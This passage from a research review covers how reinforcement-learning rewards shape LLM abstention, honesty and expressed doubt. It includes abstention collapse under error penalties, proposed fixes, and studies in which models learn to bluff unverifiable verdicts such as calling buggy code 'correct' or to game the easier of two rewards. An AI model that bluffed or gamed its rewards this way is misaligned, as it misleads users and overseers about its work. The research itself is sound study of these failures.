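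In their main comparison, the ternary models still answered some questions. Llama abstained on 53.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 83.0%, which cut Qwen's accuracy from 23.0% to 11.9%. When Wei and colleagues tested their ternary Qwen model on Natural Questions without documents, it attempted about half of them and got 23.5% right. Both teams started from the same Qwen model and used the same three scores, so the training questions and settings evidently matter a lot.

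### The theory of collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a penalty for errors can drive a model towards abstaining when three conditions hold. First, the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold, so answering every question would lose points on average. Second, the model can choose to abstain during training. Third, all questions share one mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and this mechanism relies on a signal with a limited range. Because the mechanism is shared, training on one question shifts the decision on all the others.

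The theorem also assumes that training is smooth and continuous and that the drift penalty has only a small effect. Under these assumptions, the average reward starts below zero and rises towards it, with the gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The reward rises because the model answers less and less, but a developer who watches only the reward curve will see steady improvement.

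The failure comes from sharing parameters across questions. If each question had its own parameters, the model would learn to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The theorem covers only a finite period of training. The model can eventually escape the failure, but this may take exponentially long.

The condition about losing points is easy to meet. With a penalty of 1, it holds whenever the model gets fewer than half of the training questions right. With a confidence target of 0.9, it holds whenever the model gets fewer than 90% right. Stricter targets therefore carry a greater risk of collapse, even though they sound safer.

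### Why the drift penalty may not help

Developers often rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent this sort of runaway change. The usual version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. Let $s$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ the log-odds before training, $m$ the expected reward of an attempt and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Considering only the decision to answer, training pushes $v$ by

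$$s(1-s)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

The term with $\beta$ pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, and it grows as the model moves away from it. But the factor $s(1-s)$ multiplies both this term and the reward term. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. As the model gets close to never answering, the pull back therefore weakens along with the reward signal.

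The KL penalty for never answering is also small. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time, never answering gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. This subtracts 0.002 points per question at the weight of 0.001 used for R1-Zero, and 0.085 at DeepSeekMath's weight of 0.04. Under the ternary reward, a model that is right 35% of the time loses an average of 0.3 points per attempt, so it scores higher by never answering at either weight. Che and colleagues note that the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one, would grow without limit as the share of answers approached zero, but this version is not commonly used.

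Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem once answers become rare, because it cancels out the size of the penalty. If seven responses in a group of eight abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer gets +2.65, so the model learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, whatever target the developer chose.

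Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could read the exact probability that the model would answer. The penalty was 4.5, which set the threshold at about 82%. The model got four-fifths of the training questions right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time.

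On 500 held-out questions of the easy kind, the smaller model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, in all three runs. The model could still answer correctly, getting 94% to 97% right when forced to respond. In a control, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, so that signal had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. The larger model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps in its single run. It kept abstaining for about 6,000 more steps and then resumed answering many of the questions.

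These experiments show that the mechanism is real, but the researchers built them to meet its conditions. They did not test free-form refusals, and the theorem does not fully cover an ordinary language model, in which the same parameters decide whether to answer and what to write. The researchers attribute TruthRL's success to training data that probably did not meet the condition about losing points. This is plausible because the binary Llama model answered 60% of CRAG questions correctly when it had documents. The results from Gao and colleagues also fit, but are only suggestive because they cover two models. On Natural Questions, binary training brought Llama to 56.3% accuracy and Qwen to only 37.0%, and it was Qwen that almost stopped answering under the ternary reward.

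### KARL's two stages

Gao and colleagues propose KARL, a method that scores an abstention by comparing it with the model's other responses to the same question. If any response in the group is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and an abstention scores −1, like a wrong answer. If none is correct, an abstention scores +1. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar with labels fixed before training, but it lowered truthfulness on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspected that the labels went out of date as the model improved. KARL updates its estimate of what the model knows with every group of responses.

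This reward does not fix the problem with the groups that cause the collapse. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions produces the same advantages as under the ternary reward. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a binary reward, which gives such groups no training signal, and the other half use the new reward, which preserves some abstention. In the second, all the questions use the new reward.

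The results below are for Natural Questions, which also supplied the training data. Each cell gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Training, from Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
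| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

KARL was 3 to 4 points more accurate than the untrained models and 11 to 14 points less accurate than binary training. Most of its benefit over the ternary reward seems to come from training in two stages. When Llama trained on the new reward from the start, it got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, close to the ternary result. When the first stage used only the binary reward, abstention disappeared and did not return, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

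Whether KARL is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that also gives weight to answering more questions, and KARL scores higher on both models. If wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, as Wei and colleagues do, KARL still scores higher on Llama, by 26.0 to 23.4, but the ternary reward scores higher on Qwen, by 6.8 to 2.1. KARL also punishes a model for abstaining if at least one answer in the group is correct, which is a lenient test of knowledge. A model that is right 10% of the time will pass it in 57% of groups of eight.

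### TIAR's sliding reward

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make the value of abstaining depend on how well the attempts in the group did. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts were correct, an abstention is worth

$$1 - 2p$$

When every attempt fails, $p$ is 0 and the reward for abstaining is +1, the same as for a correct answer. When half the attempts succeed, abstaining gets 0, as it does under the ternary reward. When all succeed, it gets −1, the same as a wrong answer.

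Putting this value directly into the reward raises the group average on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare correct answers. In a trial of that version, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the plain ternary reward. TIAR instead calculates the ordinary ternary advantages and then adds $1-2p$ to those of the abstentions. In the group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, this raises the abstention's advantage from +0.44 to +0.87.

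TIAR keeps the threshold for abstaining at 50% and strengthens the ternary incentive on both sides of it. It punishes needless abstention on easy questions more severely, but it also raises the advantage of abstaining from +1.73 to +2.73 in a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions. If Gao and colleagues are right about which groups cause collapse, this larger advantage could make collapse worse.

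Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for only 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions, so their experiments barely test for collapse. They evaluated the models on AbstentionBench using F1, which combines the share of questions a model should decline that it does decline with the share of its refusals that are warranted. With Llama, TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with average accuracy of 72.6% against 72.7%. Pan and colleagues claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but they count ties and use whichever of the two models did better. Each result comes from a single run, and the ternary baseline's average accuracy is 67.07% in one comparison and 72.7% in another, a discrepancy much larger than the effects in question. TIAR seems to reduce accuracy very little, but it has yet to show a clear gain.

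### Moving abstention out of training

Che and colleagues remove the option to abstain. During training the model answers every question, and a small added component reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on correctness. The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. Since the model can't fall silent during training, the reward signal never dries up.

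The weight on correctness has to be above 1. With the Brier score alone, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 points on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports zero confidence scores 1.

With a weight of 2 and the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence cleared the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94% on these measures. The researchers compared this method with the error penalty but not with ordinary training on a binary reward for correctness, so these results don't show whether it lowers accuracy relative to that training.

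This method scores the model's reported confidence to improve calibration, but the model never learns to say "I don't know". Che and colleagues took the confidence from a component that reads the model's internal state, and did not test confidence stated in words. But this is the only one of these fixes that lets a developer change the threshold after training. TruthRL and TIAR build in a threshold of 50%, while a developer could use the same confidence reports with a threshold of 50% for a quiz and 90% for medical advice.

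## When only one of two answers can be checked

"I don't know" earns the same reward whether or not the model could have solved the problem, so training can push a model to say it every time. A false claim can also earn a guaranteed reward if the grading program can't check it.

Suppose a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the function fails, a program can run the function on that input and confirm the answer. No test can confirm "correct", because a function that passes a thousand tests may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to say "correct" about buggy programs. In one of their examples, a function should compute the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by $n-2$ instead of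 $n-1$. Given a first term of 1, a step of 2 and $n=5$, it returns 7 instead of 9, so this input is a valid counterexample.

The researchers had a set of hidden tests that exposed every faulty function in their data. They deliberately left these out of the reward, so that each faulty function represents one with a bug that tests miss.

### The price of a bluff

Let $b$ be the reward for answering "correct", $r$ the reward for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that works, and $p$ the share of the model's counterexamples that work. A failed counterexample earns nothing. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. If $k$ of the $n$ responses in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, subtracting the group average gives these expected advantages:

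$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

The mix of responses affects the size of the push but not its direction. Training favours the honest attempt when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

and favours the bluff when this ratio is below 1. The reward for a confirmed counterexample therefore has to be more than $1/p$ times the reward for the bluff. With $p = 0.77$, $r/b$ must exceed 1.30, and with $p = 0.66$ it must exceed 1.52. A developer who pays 0.6 for "correct" and 0.7 for a confirmed bug might think that honesty earns a bonus, but at $p = 0.77$ an attempt is worth only 0.54.

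### The pull of correct programs

This comparison leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and every counterexample fails, so training pushes the model towards "correct". The same network judges both kinds of program, and some of that push carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition, under which a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

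$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The extra term $\kappa$ is the pull from the correct programs:

$$\kappa = \frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of the counterexamples, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how undecided the model is about the buggy and the correct programs. A program adds 1/4 if the model gives each verdict half the time, and nothing if it always gives the same one. On a correct program, the right verdict earns $c$ more reward than the wrong one, and in the code task $c$ equals $b$. The coupling $s$, which the researchers measure from the model's gradients, would be 0 if training on correct programs had no effect on verdicts about buggy ones, and 1 if it changed verdicts about both kinds equally.

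For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, $s$ was 0.89 and $\kappa$ was 0.92 before reinforcement learning, so the required ratio was nearly twice the simple one. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and $\kappa$ falls towards zero, so only the simple comparison remains.

The derivation treats the verdict as a single two-way choice and each update as a small step, and it replaces the coupling between each pair of programs with an average for that kind of pair. It gives the direction of one step on programs outside the current batch, but doesn't predict where a long run will end. It also assumes that advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide them, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would move the threshold on one of their models from $pr/b = 1$ to about 0.77, the point where $r$ equals $b$. They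 did not train a model that way, so the threshold is still untested for the settings many developers use.

### Survival and collapse

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. The model gets facts and if-then rules and must determine whether a goal follows from them. It can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both, but the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the uncheckable answer "correct". They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with proofs two or three levels deep. They also made "sharpened" versions of the model by first training it with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, which raised $p$.

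In the Datalog and code tasks, honesty is the share of underivable goals or buggy programs that the model identifies as such. A run survives if honesty is at least 60% at the end and collapses if it is at most 20%. The table shows the values of $pr/b$ closest to the threshold on each side, with $p$ measured before the run.

| Setting, from Bottman and Oblomkov | $p$ | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
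|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, but a ratio above 1 was not always necessary, since all four runs at 0.95 on the easier Datalog task survived. The code results are too far apart to locate a threshold, and many of the entries rest on one run. The evidence that $p$ matters as well as the rewards is better. With $r/b$ fixed at 1.39, none of the three runs from the three-level Datalog model survived, while all three from its sharpened version did. However, the sharpened model had also received more training, which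 had already settled its answers on the derivable problems.

In the mathematics experiment, "I don't know" is the unchecked verdict, because nothing tests whether the model could have solved the problem. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three scores leaves the advantages unchanged and puts "I don't know" in the place of the bluff, with $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. The paper's honesty score for this experiment is therefore the share of problems the model answers. A model that guessed at everything would score 100%, and admitting ignorance lowers the score even on a problem the model would have got wrong.

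The predicted threshold for abstaining was a penalty of 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94%, because training had raised its accuracy above 75%, the point at which answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

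### The checker and the lottery

Runs can survive below the threshold because $p$ changes during training. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a random reward. An honest verdict received $r$ with a probability fixed at the model's starting success rate, whether or not the supporting list was valid. Both rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the checker's average rose as the model improved.

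Below the threshold, training favours the bluff in every group that contains both kinds of response, so honest attempts become rarer. With a checker, the remaining attempts also succeed more often. On the easier Datalog task at a ratio of 0.95, attempts had to succeed about 81% of the time to break even, and their success rate rose from 77% to 86–87% over 160 steps. Honesty fell as low as 6% in one run, but all four runs ended between 68% and 85%. The four matching lottery runs ended at 1% or less.

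In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. By the end of the runs at 0.95, attempts succeeded 12 points more often than the starting model's. The researchers attribute about 11 of those points to better answers and about one to the model attempting easier problems.

The researchers describe this as a race between improving attempts and spreading bluffs, and they built a simulation to predict which would win. For the harder Datalog task at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded its prediction before the runs finished: each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but this supports the prediction only weakly, since three failures would be unsurprising even if the true chance were a good deal higher. The simulation also predicted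 that these runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs, and from step 60 onwards they all did. They ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

### The early dip and the ceiling

Just above the threshold, honesty first falls and then rises, because $\kappa$ starts out large. On the easier Datalog task, the dip was mild. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to at least 94%.

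On code, at a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder identified dropped from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered to only 39% by step 100. At a ratio of 0.95, the share also fell to 0% by step 30, but it stayed there. A developer who looked at step 30 could not have told which run would recover.

Removing the correct programs from training makes $\kappa$ zero, and in the one run without them, the dip disappeared. The coder identified 92% of the buggy programs by step 10, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

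Raising the reward for confirmed bugs similarly makes the model more likely to call correct programs buggy. Above a certain ratio, this effect is stronger than the effect of training on correct programs, which makes the model more likely to call them correct. From the measured couplings, Bottman and Oblomkov estimate this ceiling at about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. Each cell below gives the share of buggy programs the model called buggy, then the share of correct programs it called correct, at the end of training.

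| $pr/b$, from Bottman and Oblomkov | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% / 80% | 65% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% / 79% | 66% / 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% / 45% | 87% / 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The test set has equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so a model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each kind. For the Qwen coder, this was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. For Phi, it was 69.5%, 72% and 69.5%. Even the best setting improved accuracy only slightly, and a ratio of 3 made the Qwen coder less accurate than it was before training. The range of ratios that work is also very narrow, since honesty rises from the first step only above a ratio of about 2.1. On Datalog the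 side effect was small, because a proved "derivable" earned 1, so the models kept a stronger incentive to give that answer.

Larger models trained to repair code show the same kind of spillover. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters only on buggy programs, rewarding them for passing the tests. When the models were then asked to fix 1,512 correct programs, the share they left unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3%, from 36.6% to 30.7% and from 31.1% to 26.9%, respectively, compared with the original models. These models could not bluff by giving an unchecked verdict, so the result is relevant to the ceiling and the buggy-only run but not to the threshold. Overall, the trained models broke slightly fewer of the correct programs than the original models did. Adding a reward for necessary edits raised the share left unchanged to between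 46% and 52%, even though training still included no correct programs.

### Paying generously, then cutting

The success rate rises under a checker, so a developer can start with a high ratio $r/b$ and lower it later. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest training above the threshold until the model's success rate multiplied by the lower $r/b$ exceeds 1. By then the model's verdicts on the other class of problems have also settled, so lowering the ratio should not cause a dip.

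On the easier Datalog task, they trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original $p$. By then the success rate had risen to 87%, which made the effective ratio 1.06, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps. In another run, they replaced the checker with a lottery until they cut the ratio, and the success rate did not rise during that time. They brought the checker back at the cut, but honesty fell to 29% over the next 80 steps. By 100 steps after the cut, honesty had recovered to 83% and the success rate had risen from 76% to 85%.

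On the harder task, sharpening served as the generous phase and raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs at $r/b = 1.39$ then stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%. Without the generous phase, runs with the same rewards dropped to lows of 4% to 15% honest before ending at 20% to 47%.

The schedule clearly helped, but the comparison favours it. The sharpened model had 200 extra training steps, and all three of its runs started from the same copy. Sharpening also relied on checking both verdicts, which is possible in Datalog but not in the code problem that motivates the work. The researchers didn't try the schedule on code, where a generous phase at a ratio of 3 would reach the ceiling.

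### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every problem derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the easier-task model's activations before reinforcement learning. The probe separated the two kinds of problem with 99% accuracy. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models.

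After training, the probe still separated the two kinds of problem, ranking a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But training had raised the scores of underivable problems so much that, with its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55% to 98% of them derivable.

This is better evidence than a probe fitted after training, which might pick up a signal the model never used. Before training, this model used the distinction, or something closely tied to it, to answer 99% of underivable problems correctly. The result supports the claim that the collapse changed the model's answers more than its internal representations. It doesn't establish an intention to deceive, which the word "bluff" might suggest, and the researchers ran the probe only on Datalog.

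### Larger models and ordinary rewards

The models in *Honesty Is a Race* have at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps or fewer, with rewards designed to make bluffing possible. But other work supports the simple comparison between a sure reward and an uncertain one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a version for two rewards of equal size. In their idealized model, GRPO converges on whichever reward is easier to obtain reliably, whatever the model did at first. They tested this on models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, for example by adding a reward for short answers to the one for correct answers. One trained model answered only "1" when asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22% of problems within four attempts when trained on the sum of the two rewards, compared with 58%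 when short answers earned the extra reward only if they were correct.

Arora and colleagues found a similar boundary in a maze where a small neural network could try for a goal or retreat to a safe square. Training produced useful behaviour when the reward for retreating was below the network's success rate. At every fixed reward of 0.3 or more that they tried, the network soon did nothing but retreat. The same arithmetic applies to bluffing, although the researchers wanted the network to retreat sometimes, whereas a bluff is never wanted.

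Ordinary code rewards run tests, so answering "correct" on a buggy program earns the reward only if the tests miss the bug. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied checkers that make random errors. They predicted that training would improve a model as long as the checker accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, and make it worse if the reverse were true. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems matched the prediction. If tests catch 80% of buggy programs, a bluff earns only $0.2b$ on average, and a much smaller reward for counterexamples is enough. But a bluff still earns $b$ every time on programs whose bugs the tests miss, and a model that learned to recognize those programs could learn to bluff on them.

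Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter code judge called Arbiter with a reward of this kind. They first tried rewarding only the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the number of times it ran code fell from about five per program to less than one.

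In the final version, a correct rejection earned 0.05, or up to 1 if it came with a counterexample that broke the program. An answer of "accepted" earned 1 if the official tests agreed. Arbiter's accuracy on a new benchmark rose from 71% to 87%. Deng and colleagues also tried a separate penalty of 0.5 for wrongly accepting a program, but left it out. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of acceptances that were right from 78% to 81% and lowered the share of correct programs that the judge accepted from 77% to 63%.

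Their reward can still favor accepting a program whose bugs the official tests miss. A counterexample that exposes such a bug gets a bonus of 0.1, for a total of about 1.1, while accepting the program gets 1. By the simple comparison, a model that believes the program is faulty gets more reward on average for saying so only if roughly nine in ten of its counterexamples work. On 1,046 faulty programs that had passed their original tests, Arbiter rejected 83% and found a working counterexample for 51%, so about 61% of its counterexamples worked. At that rate, the required $r/b$ is about 1.65. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 89%, which would lower the required $r/b$ to about 1.13.

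Arbiter sometimes catches such bugs. One program had a perfect official score in an American programming contest, but it contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of a group's size. Arbiter put all 200,000 cows in the problem into one group, and the program exceeded the time limit.

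## What happens to expressions of doubt

Researchers use "hedging" for several kinds of behaviour, and a correctness score affects them differently. A model may express doubt in its chain of thought, with words like "wait" or "maybe". It may tell the user that its answer could be wrong. It may also vary its choice when it faces the same situation repeatedly, picking one option 60% of the time and another 40%.

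Doubt in the chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can change the answer. If "wait, is 9 prime?" leads the model to correct its list of primes, the response scores 1, and training reinforces the doubt along with the rest of the response. A doubt that doesn't change the answer just uses some tokens, which affects the score only if the response then reaches its length limit before giving the answer.

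A hedge that follows the answer can't change the score. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and ends four of the responses with "I may have miscounted". One of those four is correct, as are three of the other four. The group average is 0.5, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The advantages of the hedged responses add up to −1 and those of the others to +1, so training makes the hedge rarer, even though it was a useful warning. If all eight responses had contained the hedge, their advantages would have added up to zero. Training therefore directly discourages hedges that separate bad attempts from good ones at the same question, but not ones that mark the whole question as hard.

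Spreading bets lowers the average score. If one option succeeds with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, a model that picks the first in a fraction $s$ of cases earns

$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

on average. This is a straight line in $s$, so unless the options are equally good, the maximum is always at one end, where the model picks the better option every time.

### Counts of doubt words

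Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 with GRPO, scoring only the final answer. They then searched its reasoning on AIME 2025 for self-corrections such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", hedges such as "perhaps", and admissions of ignorance such as "I don't know". GRPO markedly reduced self-corrections as a share of all tokens. They also trained a version with an extra reward for showing more confidence at promising points in the reasoning than at unpromising ones. This version mostly used these expressions about as often as the original model did.

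That contrast depends on the counting method. When Wang and colleagues counted phrases per response instead of per token, the version with the extra reward used fewer hedges and admissions of ignorance than either the original model or the GRPO model. Their phrase lists are also crude. They include "around", "approximately" and "I cannot", which have ordinary uses in mathematics, and "let me think" is listed as a self-correction.

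Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, started from the same distilled model and found that GRPO made it express more doubt. They counted how often ten marker words appeared in each response, and had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.4 per response before training and 24.4 after, and the number varied more between responses after training.

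The length limit may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues allowed about 8,000 tokens per response in training, and Kim and colleagues allowed 20,480. Under the tighter limit, a model that keeps doubting and checking its work is more likely to run out of tokens before it answers, and so to miss the reward. The teams also used different training problems, and neither tested which difference mattered.

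The effect also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-8B can run with or without extended thinking. With thinking on, it used even more doubt words than the R1 distillation, and GRPO reduced them while accuracy on two competition benchmarks stayed roughly stable. With thinking off, it used few doubt words, and GRPO increased them as its training score rose. When the researchers varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512 in that mode, the model tended to express more doubt after training on more problems. These results fit the idea that a correctness reward preserves doubts that help the model find answers and reduces the excess.

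Counts like these don't show whether an expression of doubt reflects a real check or a verbal habit. A better test is to insert one and see what the model writes next. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) does this at successive training checkpoints, with neutral filler words for comparison.

### Removing doubt from the reasoning

Other experiments removed expressions of doubt on purpose, to test whether they help a model reach the right answer. These experiments don't test how an outcome-only reward affects those expressions. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by much of the same team, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to reason without expressing uncertainty. They then fine-tuned each model to imitate 800 of the resulting solutions, all with correct answers.

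| Model, from Kim and colleagues | AIME 2024 accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 32B | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 32-billion-parameter model went from solving 24 to solving 13. The drop for Qwen2.5-7B, from four to two, means little by itself, but all five models got worse.

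The self-distillation study includes a control, missing from this comparison, for the harm that fine-tuning on any 800 solutions might cause. The 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on 800 of its own ordinary correct solutions, but to 20.2% after training on 800 correct solutions it had written with a worked solution in view. The second set contained far less doubt, but its solutions were also about a sixth as long, so the larger drop may be due to missing steps as well as missing doubt.

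Kim and colleagues also tried two interventions without retraining. In the first, they blocked nine doubt words while the R1 distillations were writing, which lowered the models' scores by around 10%, although the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. In the second, they cut off failed attempts by two base models and added a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting them continue. Around 15% of these attempts then reached the correct answer. Some attempts also succeeded without the remark because the model got another try. But when the researchers kept the first 90% of a failed attempt, another try alone almost never worked, while adding the remark still helped.

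Most of the doubts that reasoning models express are false alarms. When models corrected themselves without a visible error, their reasoning had actually gone wrong only 24% of the time on average, so "wait" is not a reliable sign of a mistake. Checking can still help, because many errors in these transcripts produced no contradiction that would have exposed them.

### Learning from a teacher that has the answer

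Self-distillation can unintentionally suppress expressions of doubt. One copy of the model solves the problem, while another, the teacher, sees a correct solution and supplies target probabilities for each token. Because the teacher has the solution, it has little reason to express doubt. On 100 hard problems, Kim and colleagues found that the model distilled from R1 used 182.5 doubt markers per response without the solution and 8.8 with it. Much of this drop came from shorter responses, which went from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, but the markers also fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

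After training to match such a teacher, the model's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC23. GPT-5.4 counted 9.2 expressions of uncertainty per response, less than half as many as before. Yet the same method had improved performance in chemistry while making responses shorter, with fewer expressions of doubt. The researchers point out that the chemistry questions came from only six main problem types, so the model could learn a routine for each, whereas in mathematics it had to solve unfamiliar kinds of problem.

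Shorter reasoning isn't always worse in mathematics either. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) extended self-distillation by also training the model to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher. Compared with ordinary self-distillation, this produced shorter reasoning and smaller changes in expressed doubt, and it raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four competition benchmarks from 49.5% to 55.4%.

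Kim and colleagues tested the value of doubt during outcome-reward training by running GRPO on the R1 distillation while capping the advantage of every doubt marker at −0.5, even in correct responses. The model wrote shorter responses and became less accurate than with ordinary GRPO. This loss of accuracy may help explain why outcome-only reward might preserve doubt. The experiment doesn't show that such a reward suppresses doubt, because the added penalty caused the suppression here.

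### From a spread of bets to a decision

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied bets in a game where they could calculate the right degree of uncertainty. A player has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a small share of games, $v$, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. After the key has failed $k$ times, the probability that the lock has changed is

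$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,0.2^k}$$

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched to the hammer with this probability. They then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within the step limit. The table shows the probability the models assigned to the hammer.

| Situation, from Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Correct belief that the lock changed | Before RL | After RL |
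|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Lock changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| Lock changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

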